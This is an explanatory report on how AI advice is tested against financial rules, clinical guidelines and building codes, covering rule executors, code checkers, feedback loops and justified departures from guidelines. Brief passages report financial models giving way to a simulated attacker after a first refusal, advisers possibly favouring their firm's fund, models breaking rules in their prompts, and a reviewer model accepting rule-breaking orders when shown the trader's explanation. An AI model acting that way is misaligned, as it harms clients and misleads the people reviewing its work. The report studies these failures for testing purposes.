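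Clients may also persist when a model doesn't give them what they ask for. Jinru Ding, Chao Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, tested financial models in four-turn conversations with a simulated attacker who changed tactics after each reply. Violations rose sharply in the second turn, so a model that refuses an improper request once may agree when the user asks again. Most clients are not attackers, but an impatient one may well keep asking for a portfolio without answering the adviser's questions.

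Costs and conflicts of interest need separate tests. Ross and Lo's product list gave no charges, so their models could not compare costs or tell the client what the advice would cost. A tester could add two funds that are nearly identical except in price, and check whether the adviser discloses the difference and justifies any choice of the more expensive one. The tester could then check for a conflict of interest by changing only which fund belongs to the adviser's own firm. If the recommendation switches to match, the adviser is favouring the firm's fund, which a single answer would not reveal.

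Firms also have to record why they gave the advice, and a model can easily write a convincing reason. Searching the web made GPT-5.4's portfolios less tailored to each client, yet two judge models preferred the explanations it wrote after searching, rating them deeper in 83% of comparisons and at least as relevant to the client's profile in almost all.

A written reason can also make a reviewer miss more violations. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to review 128 orders that broke the simulation's rules. It wrongly accepted 8 when given only the order, the account and the rules, and 19 when also given the trader's explanation. It accepted 2 when explicitly told to check the order against the rules. Reviewers of AI advice should therefore compare the portfolio with the client's facts before reading the model's reasons.

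## Running clinical guidelines as computer rules

In the trading simulation, ordinary software could reject every order that broke a rule because someone had written the rules as code. Medical researchers have tried to do the same with clinical guidelines since long before language models existed. They build rule executors, which are programs that apply the encoded guidelines and always give the same result for the same input. These programs can't read a doctor's notes, so some researchers now pair them with language models that can.

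### Arden Syntax and its successors

In 1989 experts from universities, government and industry met at a Columbia University retreat centre to agree on a common way of writing medical rules for computers. Their language, Arden Syntax, became a formal standard in 1992. Each rule names the data it needs, the logic to apply and the action that follows, as Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of the Arden Syntax*, explain. In simplified form, a rule for the heart failure drug that auditors looked for in doctors' records might be:

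```
data:    ef = latest ejection fraction in the record
logic:   if heart_failure and ef < 40 and not on_ace_inhibitor
action:  recommend an ACE inhibitor
```

The ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat.

An Arden rule encodes a single decision. PROforma and several similar languages can describe a whole plan as a sequence of decisions and actions over time, according to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*.

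A US hospital today is most likely to encounter computer-run guidelines in Clinical Quality Language (CQL). The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid has published quality measures in it since 2019. Translating a written criterion into code can easily introduce errors. MITRE's *Clinical Quality Language (CQL)*, a guide for researchers, gives an example in which the written criterion is a blood sugar measure (HbA1c) "greater than 6.5%", but the code also accepts a patient at exactly 6.5%.

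### Why executable guidelines spread slowly

Lack of benefit doesn't seem to be the reason. Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, cite two reviews in which computer systems that support clinical decisions improved practice in 64% and 68% of trials. The first problem is in the first line of the example, which assumes that the record holds the ejection fraction as a number, when it may appear only in the text of a scan report. When Lamy and colleagues encoded five French guidelines, they found that records often lacked facts their rules needed, such as whether an earlier drug had worked or caused side effects, so they had to add dialog boxes for the doctor to enter them.

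Hospitals also store the same fact in different ways. Arden's designers left each hospital to write its own database query inside curly braces, so anyone who borrowed a rule had to rewrite that part. Programmers still call this the "curly braces problem". Jenders and colleagues expected version 3 of the language to replace the braces with a standard data model. HL7, which maintains the standard, announced that version for trial use on its *Arden Syntax* page in March 2025, 33 years after the first.

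Somebody also has to keep the rules current. When advice on one class of diabetes drugs changed, Lamy and colleagues modified two rules, which took a few hours, mostly spent updating and rerunning the tests. That is little work for one guideline, but CPGBench alone drew on 3,418. Arden's designers hoped clinicians would write the rules themselves, but programmers did most of the writing and asked for more powerful features. Jenders and colleagues accept that clinicians may no longer be able to inspect the code without special tools.

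Language models can now do much of the translation of guidelines into rules. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert recommendations on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 rules. Three clinicians found most of the translations correct. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent".

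### How MedDEx divides the work

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* describes MedDEx (Medical Decision Execution), a system from October 2026 that uses a language model before and after running the rules, but not to run them. In one case, a surgeon had removed a patient's 1.8 cm lung tumour, which had a mutation in the EGFR gene. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer.

1. The language model reads the record and fills in a fixed set of facts, including the tumour's size, the affected node, the mutation and the completed surgery. It does not work out the stage.
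2. The rule executor computes the stage from those facts. It returns T1b for the tumour, N1 for the node and M0 for no distant spread. It then follows the guideline's decision graph. Because the cancer has not spread and surgery is complete, it arrives at the branch for treatment after surgery.
3. The language model receives the guideline text for that branch and writes the plan. Here it recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's own doctor had.

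A rival system missed the cancerous node in the same record, and another never determined whether the patient had already had surgery. MedDEx stores the result of every step, so a reviewer who finds a bad plan can see whether the error was in the facts, the stage, the branch or the writing.

The executor only partly controls the plan. If a branch permits several treatments, the model chooses among them. The rules determine only which guideline text the model is given, and no later step checks that the plan follows it.

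### What the rules added

The researchers tested MedDEx with two open models of 8 billion parameters each, which are small by current standards. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases based on 440 guideline decision trees, and a judge model scores how well each answer agrees with the guideline's conclusion. MedGUIDE is the set of multiple-choice cancer questions.

| | Qwen3 8B alone | Qwen3 8B in MedDEx | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Llama 3.1 8B in MedDEx |
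|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP: agreement with the conclusion (out of 100) | 83.2 | 96.3 | 74.3 | 92.2 |
| MEGA-CDP: similarity to the correct path (out of 100) | 77.6 | 80.7 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| MedGUIDE: correct answers | 68.8% | 69.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

The gain on MEGA-CDP is large, but the setting is favourable because the researchers compiled the executor's rules from the same decision trees that define the correct answers. They gave every competing method the same guideline content, so the comparison is fair, but it measures how well a system follows an existing tree. A hospital starting from a PDF of a guideline would first have to build the decision tree.

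On MedGUIDE, the rules added only one to three points and beat the best competing method by less than half a point. According to the paper, this is because several answers can remain possible after the executor finishes. GPT-4.1 did better with only the tree in its prompt, so a stronger model probably helps more on these questions than rules do.

MedDEx's clearer advantage there is efficiency. It needed 2.0 model calls and 1.1 seconds per question with Qwen3 8B. MedAgents, in which several copies of a model act as specialists and discuss the case, needed 20.7 calls and 152 seconds and scored slightly lower.

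Adding the rules to the prompt improved a small model's choices, but the executor still did better. The researchers gave both the same patient facts, including the correct stage, and had each choose among nine lung cancer scenarios. The model chose the expected scenario in 38.3% of cases when the prompt only listed the scenarios, and in 59.5% when it also contained the rules for choosing. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't help (58.3%). The executor chose the expected scenario in 79.9% of cases. Its other choices are not all errors, because a keyword program had inferred the expected scenario from the treating doctor's plan, and doctors sometimes depart from guidelines.

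A much larger model would probably apply nine written rules more reliably, but the paper didn't test one. In the trading simulation, even the newest models submitted orders that broke rules in their prompts, so the evidence for using an executor doesn't come only from small models.

### Correct rules with wrong facts

MedDEx did much worse at staging cancers from real records. The researchers tested it on 1,000 cases from Chinese hospitals, each in Chinese and English, collected by Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Multimodal Real-World Clinical Reasoning for Precision Lung Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment*. With three small models, MedDEx got the exact stage right in 18% to 32% of cases, compared with at most 3.4% when the same models were simply asked for the stage.

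An exact stage needs all three parts to be correct. For one model on the English records, MedDEx got the tumour category right in 52% of cases, the lymph nodes in 71% and distant spread in 67%. If those errors were unrelated, all three would be right about 25% of the time (0.52 × 0.71 × 0.67), and the actual figure was 27%. The staging rules mostly compare sizes and locations with fixed categories, which is easy, so most of the errors probably came from the facts the model extracted.

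Some staging errors do no harm, because neighbouring stages can lead to the same treatment. When the researchers let the model state the stage instead of calculating it, exact staging fell from 27% to 8%, but agreement with the doctors' treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points. Poor facts in general do much more damage. In another experiment, the researchers kept the treatment rules the same and made the inputs progressively worse. The share of cases in which the executor chose the expected scenario fell from 67.0% with the full set of structured facts to 24.7% with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage.

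Model size explains part of the problem. On a sample of the same cases, Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 397B, an open model about 50 times larger, gave the exact stage in 36% to 61% of cases, depending on the language and form of the records. GPT-5.2 scored 31% to 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25% to 28%, without a stage calculator. The best method used three separate model calls to assess tumour, nodes and spread, then combined their answers with a fixed rule. It reached 75%, so one patient in four would still enter the treatment rules with the wrong stage.

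Gupta and colleagues had the same trouble with 20 invented pancreatic cancer patients. Their system missed 23% of the recommendations that applied, and 11% of those it made were wrong. Most of these errors came from facts the model left out or added, rather than from faulty rules.

Missing facts are especially risky because many executors, including theirs, treat anything absent from the record as false. In the heart failure example, a patient with no recorded ejection fraction would get no recommendation, just like a patient whose heart pumps normally. A patient who already gets an ACE inhibitor from another clinic might be prescribed a second one. An executor should distinguish "no" from "unknown" and pause for input when the unknown fact could change the result. MedDEx allows "unknown" for some facts but fills in other missing values with defaults, and the researchers did not test a version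 that declines to answer.

### Errors in the rules

A wrong rule gives the same wrong result for every patient it covers. Two coding assistants, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote MedDEx's rules. The researchers themselves checked the code against the guidelines, without independent clinical validation.

The older French project suggests that test cases alone aren't enough. Lamy and colleagues wrote 2,392 of them for their rules, and a physician's review still led to eight corrections. One changed how the rules handled diabetic patients with kidney failure.

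An executor, the program that runs the rules, allows a check that would be impractical with a language model. Lamy and colleagues ran five of their six rule sets on nearly every combination of a limited set of patient facts, turned the results back into a decision tree and compared the tree with the guideline. They found, for example, that one rule ranked a class of drugs below statins for all patients with abnormal blood fats, when that ranking was correct only for those with high cholesterol.

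### Constraining an answer and checking one

MedDEx applies its rules before the model writes the plan, so the rules constrain the answer. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't insert rules into it, and a regulator certainly can't. Both need an executor that checks the product's finished answers, much as software can check a finished building design.

The French project built both kinds. One module guided the doctor to a recommended treatment, and another ran whenever the doctor wrote a prescription and raised an alert if it did not conform. An early version of the second module simply listed the recommended drugs and objected to anything else. It detected prescriptions that broke the guideline but could not explain what was wrong with them. Lamy and colleagues' experience suggests that a checker needs these extra steps:

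1. **Code the answer.** The checker has to recognise the drug, dose and combination, and match them to broader descriptions such as "any two-drug treatment that includes metformin".
2. **Find the purpose of each drug.** Doctors prescribe beta blockers for both high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat, so the checker may have to apply two guidelines.
3. **Reconstruct the history.** Whether a second-line drug is acceptable depends on whether the first-line drug failed or caused side effects.
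4. **Add what the guideline leaves unsaid.** Lamy and colleagues wrote eight general rules, such as not repeating a drug that the patient could not tolerate.
5. **Allow for exhausted options.** If the patient can't take any first-line drug, the checker must relax its rules and accept a second-line one.
6. **Explain the fault.** A doctor who prescribes a second-line drug too early needs a different message from one who prescribes a drug the guideline doesn't recommend at all.

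The French system started from coded prescriptions. An AI system's answer is usually prose, so a language model would first have to convert it into codes, and it could misread a dose or overlook a drug. The checker also needs to extract the facts from the patient's record separately. If it reuses the product's extracted facts, and the product missed a cancerous lymph node, the checker will approve a plan that doesn't fit the patient's actual condition. Its verdicts therefore need to be compared with experts' verdicts, just as a judge model's do, even though its rules never vary.

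### Recommendations that cannot be encoded

A rule needs a condition and an action. Under *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, a tool for finding obstacles in guidelines, a recommendation is not fully ready for use unless it makes clear both what to do and when. Some recommendations are clear but do not concern individual patients. For example, Gupta and colleagues could not translate into a rule a statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan, because it sets a requirement for the health service.

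Other recommendations depend on facts that nobody has recorded or can know yet. Lamy and colleagues left out advice against hypnosis for smokers because prescription records had no code for hypnosis. They also left out the type of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because doctors often learn it only by seeing whether the problem returns within a week.

Order and timing are hard for some systems, but they can be encoded. Claude Opus 4.5 consistently mishandled advice to scan the pancreas before draining the bile duct. *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations* describes a system that handled only simple links between a condition and an action, so it could not follow a pathway with several steps. Languages like PROforma exist to describe such sequences.

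Recommendations that call for judgement are the most likely to look encoded when they aren't. NICE's colon cancer recommendation could be written as "if CAPOX is suitable, offer it for 3 months", and the code would run without errors. But someone still has to decide whether CAPOX suits a frail patient with nerve damage. In a system like MedDEx, the language model decides this when it fills in the facts. A tester should mark every fact that depends on judgement and have clinicians separately check the model's answer for each one.

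Guideline authors could prevent some of these problems. *Development of computable guidelines*, a checklist for guideline panels, recommends including specialists in health information and drafting the computer version alongside the text. When panel members try to encode a phrase such as "if suitable", they will soon find out whether they agree on what it means.

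## Checking designs against engineering codes

Engineering codes should be the easiest guidelines to automate, because so many of their clauses are numerical limits. Engineers have been trying to do this since the 1960s, and software now checks some clauses well. But people still approve most designs, and their checks are less consistent than the codes' precision might suggest.

### How people check a design

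The engineer responsible for a structure normally needs a licence. In the United States, that engineer seals the drawings and takes professional responsibility for them, whatever software produced the numbers. A second engineer may check a large or unusual structure independently. For the most complex UK road bridges, a separate organisation carries out this check using its own calculations. Someone who only reads the designer's calculations can repeat the designer's mistake, just as a reviewer who reads a model's explanation can be led to accept a bad trade. In plan review, the local building authority compares the drawings with the code before it issues a permit.

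Plan reviewers disagree about the same plans, as doctors do about the same case notes. The AutoCodes project, an industry trial in the United States, had 13 jurisdictions, including Philadelphia, Houston and San Jose, review one set of plans from the retailer Target. The trial concentrated on accessibility and egress (the ways out of a building), where the rules are mostly measurements. *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, calls the results erratic. The International Code Council, which co-sponsored the trial and publishes the International Building Code, reported in 2012 that "review inconsistency is the norm, not the exception."

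The organisers also ran the design through checking software. ENR reported that a manual review usually took four or five hours and the software took about a minute. The software found a ramp that was too short, which every manual reviewer had missed. It also logged everything it checked. The manual reviewers left no such record, and one returned a single comment. "We honestly don't really know what they checked," a member of the project team told ENR. He worked for a company that sells plan-review software, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual review. The disagreement between offices also doesn't show which were right, and local amendments to the code may explain some of it, though they are unlikely to explain why every manual reviewer missed the ramp.

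### Decision tables, building models and one beam

In 1966 Steven Fenves, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, showed how to write structural design rules as decision tables. Each table lists the possible combinations of conditions, such as how a beam is supported and what it is made of, and the action to take for each combination. A combination with no action reveals a gap in the rule, and one with two different actions reveals a contradiction.

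In 2009, Georgia Tech building software researcher Charles Eastman and colleagues divided automated checking into four steps, which researchers still use. A steel beam illustrates the steps. It spans 6 metres, rests on a support at each end and carries 20 kN per metre. Its second moment of area (I) is 8,360 cm⁴, and the steel has a stiffness (E) of 210 GPa.

| Step | What happens for the beam |
|---|---|
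| Interpret the rule | Turn the clause into a test: sag must not exceed span/250 |
| Prepare the model | Find the span, supports, load, I and E in the design file |
| Execute the rule | Calculate a sag of 19.2 mm and compare it with 6,000/250 = 24 mm |
| Report the result | Pass, with 4.8 mm to spare |

The calculation uses the same formula as the floor beam at the start:

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI) = 5 × 20 × 6,000⁴ / (384 × 210,000 × 83,600,000) = 19.2 mm

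Suppose the architect moves a column and the span becomes 7 metres. The limit rises in proportion, to 28 mm, but the sag grows with the fourth power of the span and reaches 35.6 mm, so the beam fails. To pass, it would need an I of about 10,640 cm⁴. The beam would not break, though. If it is 300 mm deep, the peak bending stress is about 220 N/mm², and a common grade of structural steel yields at 355 N/mm². A checker that tested only strength would therefore approve the beam, as would one that tested the sag but took the old span from an outdated file.

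Singapore tried to automate such checks for whole buildings. Its first program, BP-Expert, worked from two-dimensional drawings. It failed partly because it covered few clauses and could not handle inconsistent data, according to *CORENET e-PlanCheck*, an article in the building technology magazine AECbytes. The replacement, e-PlanCheck, began in 2000 and worked from a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional description in which every wall and door is an object with properties.

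Even a building model lacks much of the information needed to check a rule. In Singapore, no point in an apartment may be more than 20 metres from its exit, but the standard file format described an apartment only as a collection of spaces. The developers had to add software that found the exit, located the most remote point in each room and measured the route between them. Another clause required handrails only on staircases with more than five risers. Many models stored a staircase as a single solid, so the program had to work out how many risers it had.

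Singapore has since replaced the system with CORENET X, which opened in December 2023 and lets project teams submit one coordinated building model to several agencies.

### Why automated checking spread slowly

Someone has to repeat the work done on e-PlanCheck for every code and keep the result up to date. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists two recurring problems. Codes are ambiguous, full of cross-references and often revised, and many commercial tools have their rules written into the program, where users can't inspect or change them. After e-PlanCheck, the sponsors of AutoCodes set out to convert just two chapters of the International Building Code, according to the International Code Council's *ICC, Fiatech Venture Takes Code Compliance into Digital Age*.

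Preparing the model can take as much effort as writing the rules. In the AutoCodes trial, the software applied the standards for a public space to a mechanical room and failed it, because nobody had labelled the room as mechanical. Song (2026) argues in *Engineering as Code* that such problems come from the way building models represent a design. A model records that a pipe and a wall overlap, but not whether the pipe is supposed to pass through the wall. Checkers therefore report so many false clashes that designers learn to ignore them. Many rules also find objects by name, so a firm with its own naming habits has to relabel its model before a check can run, which moves much of the manual work to an earlier stage.

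A clause can also be clear to a person but ambiguous to a program. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that a parking bay must be 2.4 metres wide and 4.8 metres long. A program could read the width the designer typed in, but that may be out of date. It could measure the bay's outline, but some models contain only painted lines that enclose no area. It could draw the smallest rectangle around the bay, but this gives the wrong width for a skewed bay. If a column stands partly inside the bay, all the methods the paper compares fail, because none measures the space left for a car.

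Writing the rule more precisely would help the programmer but make the rule harder for the building expert to read. The expert, who knows the rule's purpose, then can't inspect the code, and the programmer may not know whether the code serves that purpose.

### Feeding violations back to the model

An automated checker can also help an AI system repair its own design. A team at Fuzhou University, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, a study of structural design. A user describes a structure in words, and a language model (DeepSeek V4) proposes dimensions and materials. Ordinary software then runs a finite-element analysis, which divides the structure into small elements and calculates how far they move and how much stress they carry. A code checker compares the results with fixed limits and lists any violations.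 The language model receives the list and tries again:

next design = model(current design, violations)

For the 7-metre beam, the message would be that the sag exceeds the limit by 27%, with an instruction to deepen the section and not reduce it. The loop stops when the checker finds no violations or after ten rounds. A further step scores the design on safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the scores are low, the model proposes three alternatives, and the software analyses each one.

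The paper's example of such a message also suggests a higher grade of material. A higher grade wouldn't reduce the sag of a steel beam, because all grades of structural steel are about equally stiff. The next analysis would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to check repairs by calculation rather than rely on the model's judgment.

The researchers ran 44 cases ten times each, with and without the feedback.

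| Structure | Cases | Compliant without feedback | Compliant with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam supported at both ends | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever (fixed at one end only) | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Beam over several supports | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame of beams and columns | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

The feedback seems to have improved compliance. A single prompt, one AI agent with all the tools and five specialised agents without the loop all reached exactly 56.8%. Removing the repair step on a subset of nine cases lowered compliance from 100% to 71.1%. Compliance stayed at 100% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced DeepSeek, but this was tested in only 15 runs on five cases.

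The final designs used 5.8% less material on average. Without feedback, many designs complied because the model had made them much stronger than necessary, and the second step removed some of the excess. The average lowest safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7, which is still a wide margin.

The size of the gain depends on the mix of cases. Without feedback, 25 of the 44 cases complied, so the feedback loop could improve only the other 19, of which 15 were trusses and frames. A test with a larger share of simple beams would have shown a smaller gain. The ten repeats add little evidence because the model gave essentially the same first design every time.

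The six or so failed runs all involved frames. The loop can resize members but can't change the layout, so it can't fix a frame whose columns are in the wrong places. In the failed runs, the system reported the remaining violations, marked the design as failed and left the decision to an engineer.

In this study, a design was "compliant" if the checker found no violation of the limits the researchers had encoded. The paper lists limits on sag (span/250 for simple beams and trusses, span/200 for cantilevers, and span/300 for frames and beams over several supports), on stress, and on the slenderness of truss members in compression. A compliant design did not necessarily meet every relevant clause of the two Chinese codes for concrete and steel that the system draws on. The software analysed only flat structures that spring back when the load is removed, so a compliant frame could still fall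 sideways, out of the plane of the drawing. It could also lack fire protection.

The same checker also guided the repairs and counted the successes. Since the loop continues until a design passes that checker, a high score shows that the model can produce passing designs but can't reveal a wrongly encoded limit. Luo and colleagues did test the analysis software, which came within 3% of known answers on ten standard problems. They left a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work. A deployer could get stronger evidence by having engineers review a sample of the finished designs, or by running the sample through a checker written by someone else.

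Feedback also helped on a wider range of problems. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields. It tests most designs with simulations or other software instead of comparing them with one correct answer. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed on 34% of attempts. On a subset of 71 tasks, its pass rate reached almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback, but no model tested on the subset could design a working analog circuit even after those ten rounds. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The tasks state their own requirements, so the results measure how well models design to a specification, not how well they know an engineering code.

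### Having a model write the checker

A language model can also write the checking program itself, which would reduce the work of turning a code into software. Anand and colleagues, who work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tested this on ten rules based on real codes of practice. For each rule, an expert first writes a flowchart that settles what the clause leaves open. For the parking rule, the flowchart exempts bays on upper storeys and sends any bay 10 metres or longer to a person, because a bay that long is probably a modelling error. The expert also labels each object in a sample building model with the correct verdict.

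One AI agent then plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the sample and reports the mistakes. They repeat this for up to 30 rounds. The researchers tested the result on a second building model with different objects. They counted overlooked objects as errors, so a program that judged three bays correctly and missed a fourth scored 75%.

Average accuracy across four language models was 47% when a single agent worked from the rule alone and 85% with the full method. GPT-5.5 reached 97.6% and cost $4.59 per rule, not counting the experts' time. DeepSeek-v4-flash, which an organisation can run on its own servers, reached 95.4%. The weakest model reached only 55.6%, so the method does not make up for a poor model. The scores are for the best version of the program from each run, which may overstate accuracy if an ordinary user couldn't tell which version was best.

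Even at 97.6%, about one object in 40 gets a wrong verdict or none. An engineer can test and correct the program, then reuse it on every building, which is an advantage over asking a model for each verdict. But the programs contain hundreds of lines of geometry code, so building experts have to check them using the flowchart and the verdicts.

Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*. They trained a small model on Singapore's building rules to write code skeletons, which contain the names and arrangement of a program's parts but not the working code. They first trained it on examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward skeletons that resembled those written for a real project. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match, the trained model scored 0.71.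 Five larger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 0.87 and 0.96, although they were given one or two similar examples.

This doesn't show that the larger models misunderstood the rules, because the measure penalises a model for choosing a different name for the same function, and the small model had learned the project's names. In related work that Shi and colleagues cite, even two human experts differed by about 0.63. The skeletons were also never run on a building. Anand and colleagues give better evidence about whether a model can write a correct checker, because they tested whether the checker's verdicts were right.

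### Asking a model for the verdict

Someone in a hurry may ask a chatbot what the code requires instead of using a checker. In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire code. The best model, Grok-4, got 90% right when the prompt mentioned Hong Kong and 84% when it didn't. Most other models also did better when told the place, so engineers have good reason to name the jurisdiction in the prompt.

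Open questions were harder. Architects and fire engineers rated answers from four of the models, and the average accuracy scores were about 57 to 65 out of 100. An answer that left out critical information still scored 60, and one that cited a real but irrelevant clause scored 80, so these averages suggest that many answers were unsafe to rely on. The models were limited to short answers, which may have caused some of the omissions.

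The researchers left out 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed too much about how to grade the answers. This makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it also removes the questions on which a model's answer would be hardest to check. Two experts had approved every question and its reference answer beforehand, so having an agreed reference answer did not ensure that experts would grade other answers the same way.

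In real projects, the relevant facts are spread over many drawings. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 review tasks based on documents from public construction projects. In the task closest to a compliance review, the agent had to decide whether a contractor's submittals (documents that show what the contractor intends to supply) met the project's drawings and specifications. The best average score was 23.1 out of 100. Agents reported many problems that were not there, which would take up a reviewer's time and make the real ones easier to miss. The answer key may partly explain the low score, because professionals can reasonably differ about which problems are worth reporting.

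The agents were much better at finding documents than at interpreting drawings. With tools that extracted text and layout from the drawings, two models found the right sheet and detail every time. In another task, the researchers changed notes so that they no longer matched the objects they pointed to. The models averaged 100 when the text alone was enough to detect the error, but only 5 when they had to follow a line from the note to the object. They had often looked at images of the page, so the low score wasn't due to a lack of access to the drawing.

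These tests used models from early 2026 or earlier, and Mankodiya and colleagues ran each task only once per setup. A firm that tests an AI system for reviewing drawings should include errors that are visible only in the drawing, because a system can score well on questions about the code's text and still miss them.

### What permit offices use

Permit offices seem to use AI much less than researchers do. In a report on how these offices adopt digital tools, the International Code Council places AI in the last phase, which it calls "aspirational". Digital review often uses simpler software. For example, California's authority for healthcare construction adopted software that lets reviewers choose from a list of standard comments, according to Architect's *Code Intelligence*. This may make comments more consistent, but a person still has to find the violation.

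Madireddy and colleagues report that some city permitting departments accept compliance reports from SMARTreview, a program that checks building models against the International Building Code. In 2025 California announced that Los Angeles would get software from the Australian company Archistar to check plans for rebuilding homes lost in that January's fires. Archistar's *How AI Plan Review Software Leads to Faster Permit Approvals* describes software that combines machine learning, computer vision and fixed rules, and leaves final decisions to qualified reviewers.

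Archistar quotes the International Code Council on improvements in speed and consistency. An office also needs to know how many violations the software misses, because a reviewer who sees a clean report may look less carefully. It could measure this by adding known violations to a sample of old plans, then checking them with the software alone and again with the software and a reviewer together. The AutoCodes trial suggests that one reviewer's findings would be a poor standard of comparison, so the office would also need several reviewers to check the same plans without the software.

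### Clauses that need judgement

Applying a numerical clause takes judgement when someone has to decide what to measure. If a parking bay has a column in it, for example, an engineer has to decide whether a car can still use the space. Classification can also take judgement, such as when a room serves two purposes and the code sets a different limit for each. Once someone has recorded these decisions, software can complete the check.

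Performance clauses and alternative designs leave more to the judgment of engineers and officials. Madireddy and colleagues add that checkers struggle to assess qualities such as how well a space functions.

A checker therefore needs more verdicts than pass and fail. Anand and colleagues' programs can also return "manual check" for cases that geometry can't settle, such as an oddly shaped staircase, and "alert" for a faulty building model. A program could avoid most mistakes by sending every difficult object to a person, but that would save little work. Their test penalizes this by counting "manual check" as an error wherever the expert had given a definite verdict. A permit office could apply the same test and record how often its reviewers overturn the software's passes.

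## When departing from the guideline is justified

An answer can follow every guideline that applies and still be wrong for the person who receives it. If a test counts every departure as a failure, a system that never identifies such cases can get the best score. Doctors, investment advisers and building officials have accepted methods for departing from their rules, and testers can adapt these methods.

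### Five guidelines and one patient

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, worked out what would happen if a doctor followed all the relevant guidelines for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She has high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of moderate severity. The researchers kept her treatment as simple and cheap as they could, picking generic drugs with few daily doses and little potential for harm where the guidelines gave a choice.

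She would still take 12 drugs, in 19 doses a day at five different times, at a cost of $406.45 a month without insurance. She would also have 14 other things to do, such as exercising and following a diet. Some of the treatments could work against each other:

| Treatment | Recommended for | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen, an anti-inflammatory | Osteoarthritis | Raises blood pressure and weakens her diuretic; adds to the bleeding risk from the aspirin she takes because of her diabetes |
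| Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic | High blood pressure | Raises blood sugar and may weaken her diabetes drug |
| Calcium | Osteoporosis | May lower the level of alendronate, her other osteoporosis drug |
| Weight-bearing exercise | Osteoporosis | The diabetes guideline advises some patients with advanced nerve damage to avoid it |

Some of these conflicts are minor. Boyd and colleagues note that the diuretic's effect on blood sugar is probably small, and a patient can take calcium and alendronate at different times. The guidelines have also changed since 2005. But patients like her are common. In 1999, 48% of Americans aged 65 or over on Medicare had at least three chronic conditions. The researchers reviewed nine guidelines, and only four addressed older patients with several conditions.

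If a tester scores an AI system against each of the patient's five guidelines separately, a system that lists all 12 drugs gets full marks, and one that leaves out naproxen to protect her blood pressure loses a mark. Boyd and colleagues feared a similar effect on doctors whose pay depends on following guidelines, who might avoid patients like her. Excluding such patients from the score would not solve the problem, because doctors would then have no financial reason to improve these patients' care.

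### Exceptions in British general practice

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), introduced in 2004, pays general practices for meeting quality indicators. A practice can remove a patient from an indicator's calculation for certain reasons. Doctors long called this exception reporting, and in England it is now a "personalised care adjustment". NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) accepts these reasons:

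- The treatment is clinically unsuitable, for example because of an allergy.
- The patient has declined it after a discussion.
- The patient has not responded to at least two invitations (three for cervical screening).
- The patient has only recently joined the practice or received the diagnosis.
- The service is not available, which applies to only three indicators.

The clinician has to consider each patient individually, so a practice can't exempt everyone under a hospital consultant. An auditor must also be able to follow the decision from the record. If a patient could not tolerate a drug, the notes should include a description of the problem as well as the code for intolerance.

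In 2008–9 the median practice in England exempted 2.7% of patients across 37 clinical indicators, according to *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes* (2012). Rates vary by condition, from 1.8% for smoking to 28.5% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in England's official statistics, *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* (2026). These rates are only a rough guide to how often an AI system should depart from a guideline, because about 41% of exceptions in 2008–9 were made for logistical reasons, such as a patient having just registered, which would not justify a different recommendation.

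Exceptions can also raise a practice's pay, because its score on an indicator is

score = patients who met the indicator / (patients with the condition − patients exempted)

Suppose 63 of a practice's 100 patients with heart disease have controlled blood pressure, and full payment requires 70%. If the practice exempts ten of the other patients, it raises its score from 63% to 70% (63/90) without treating anyone better.

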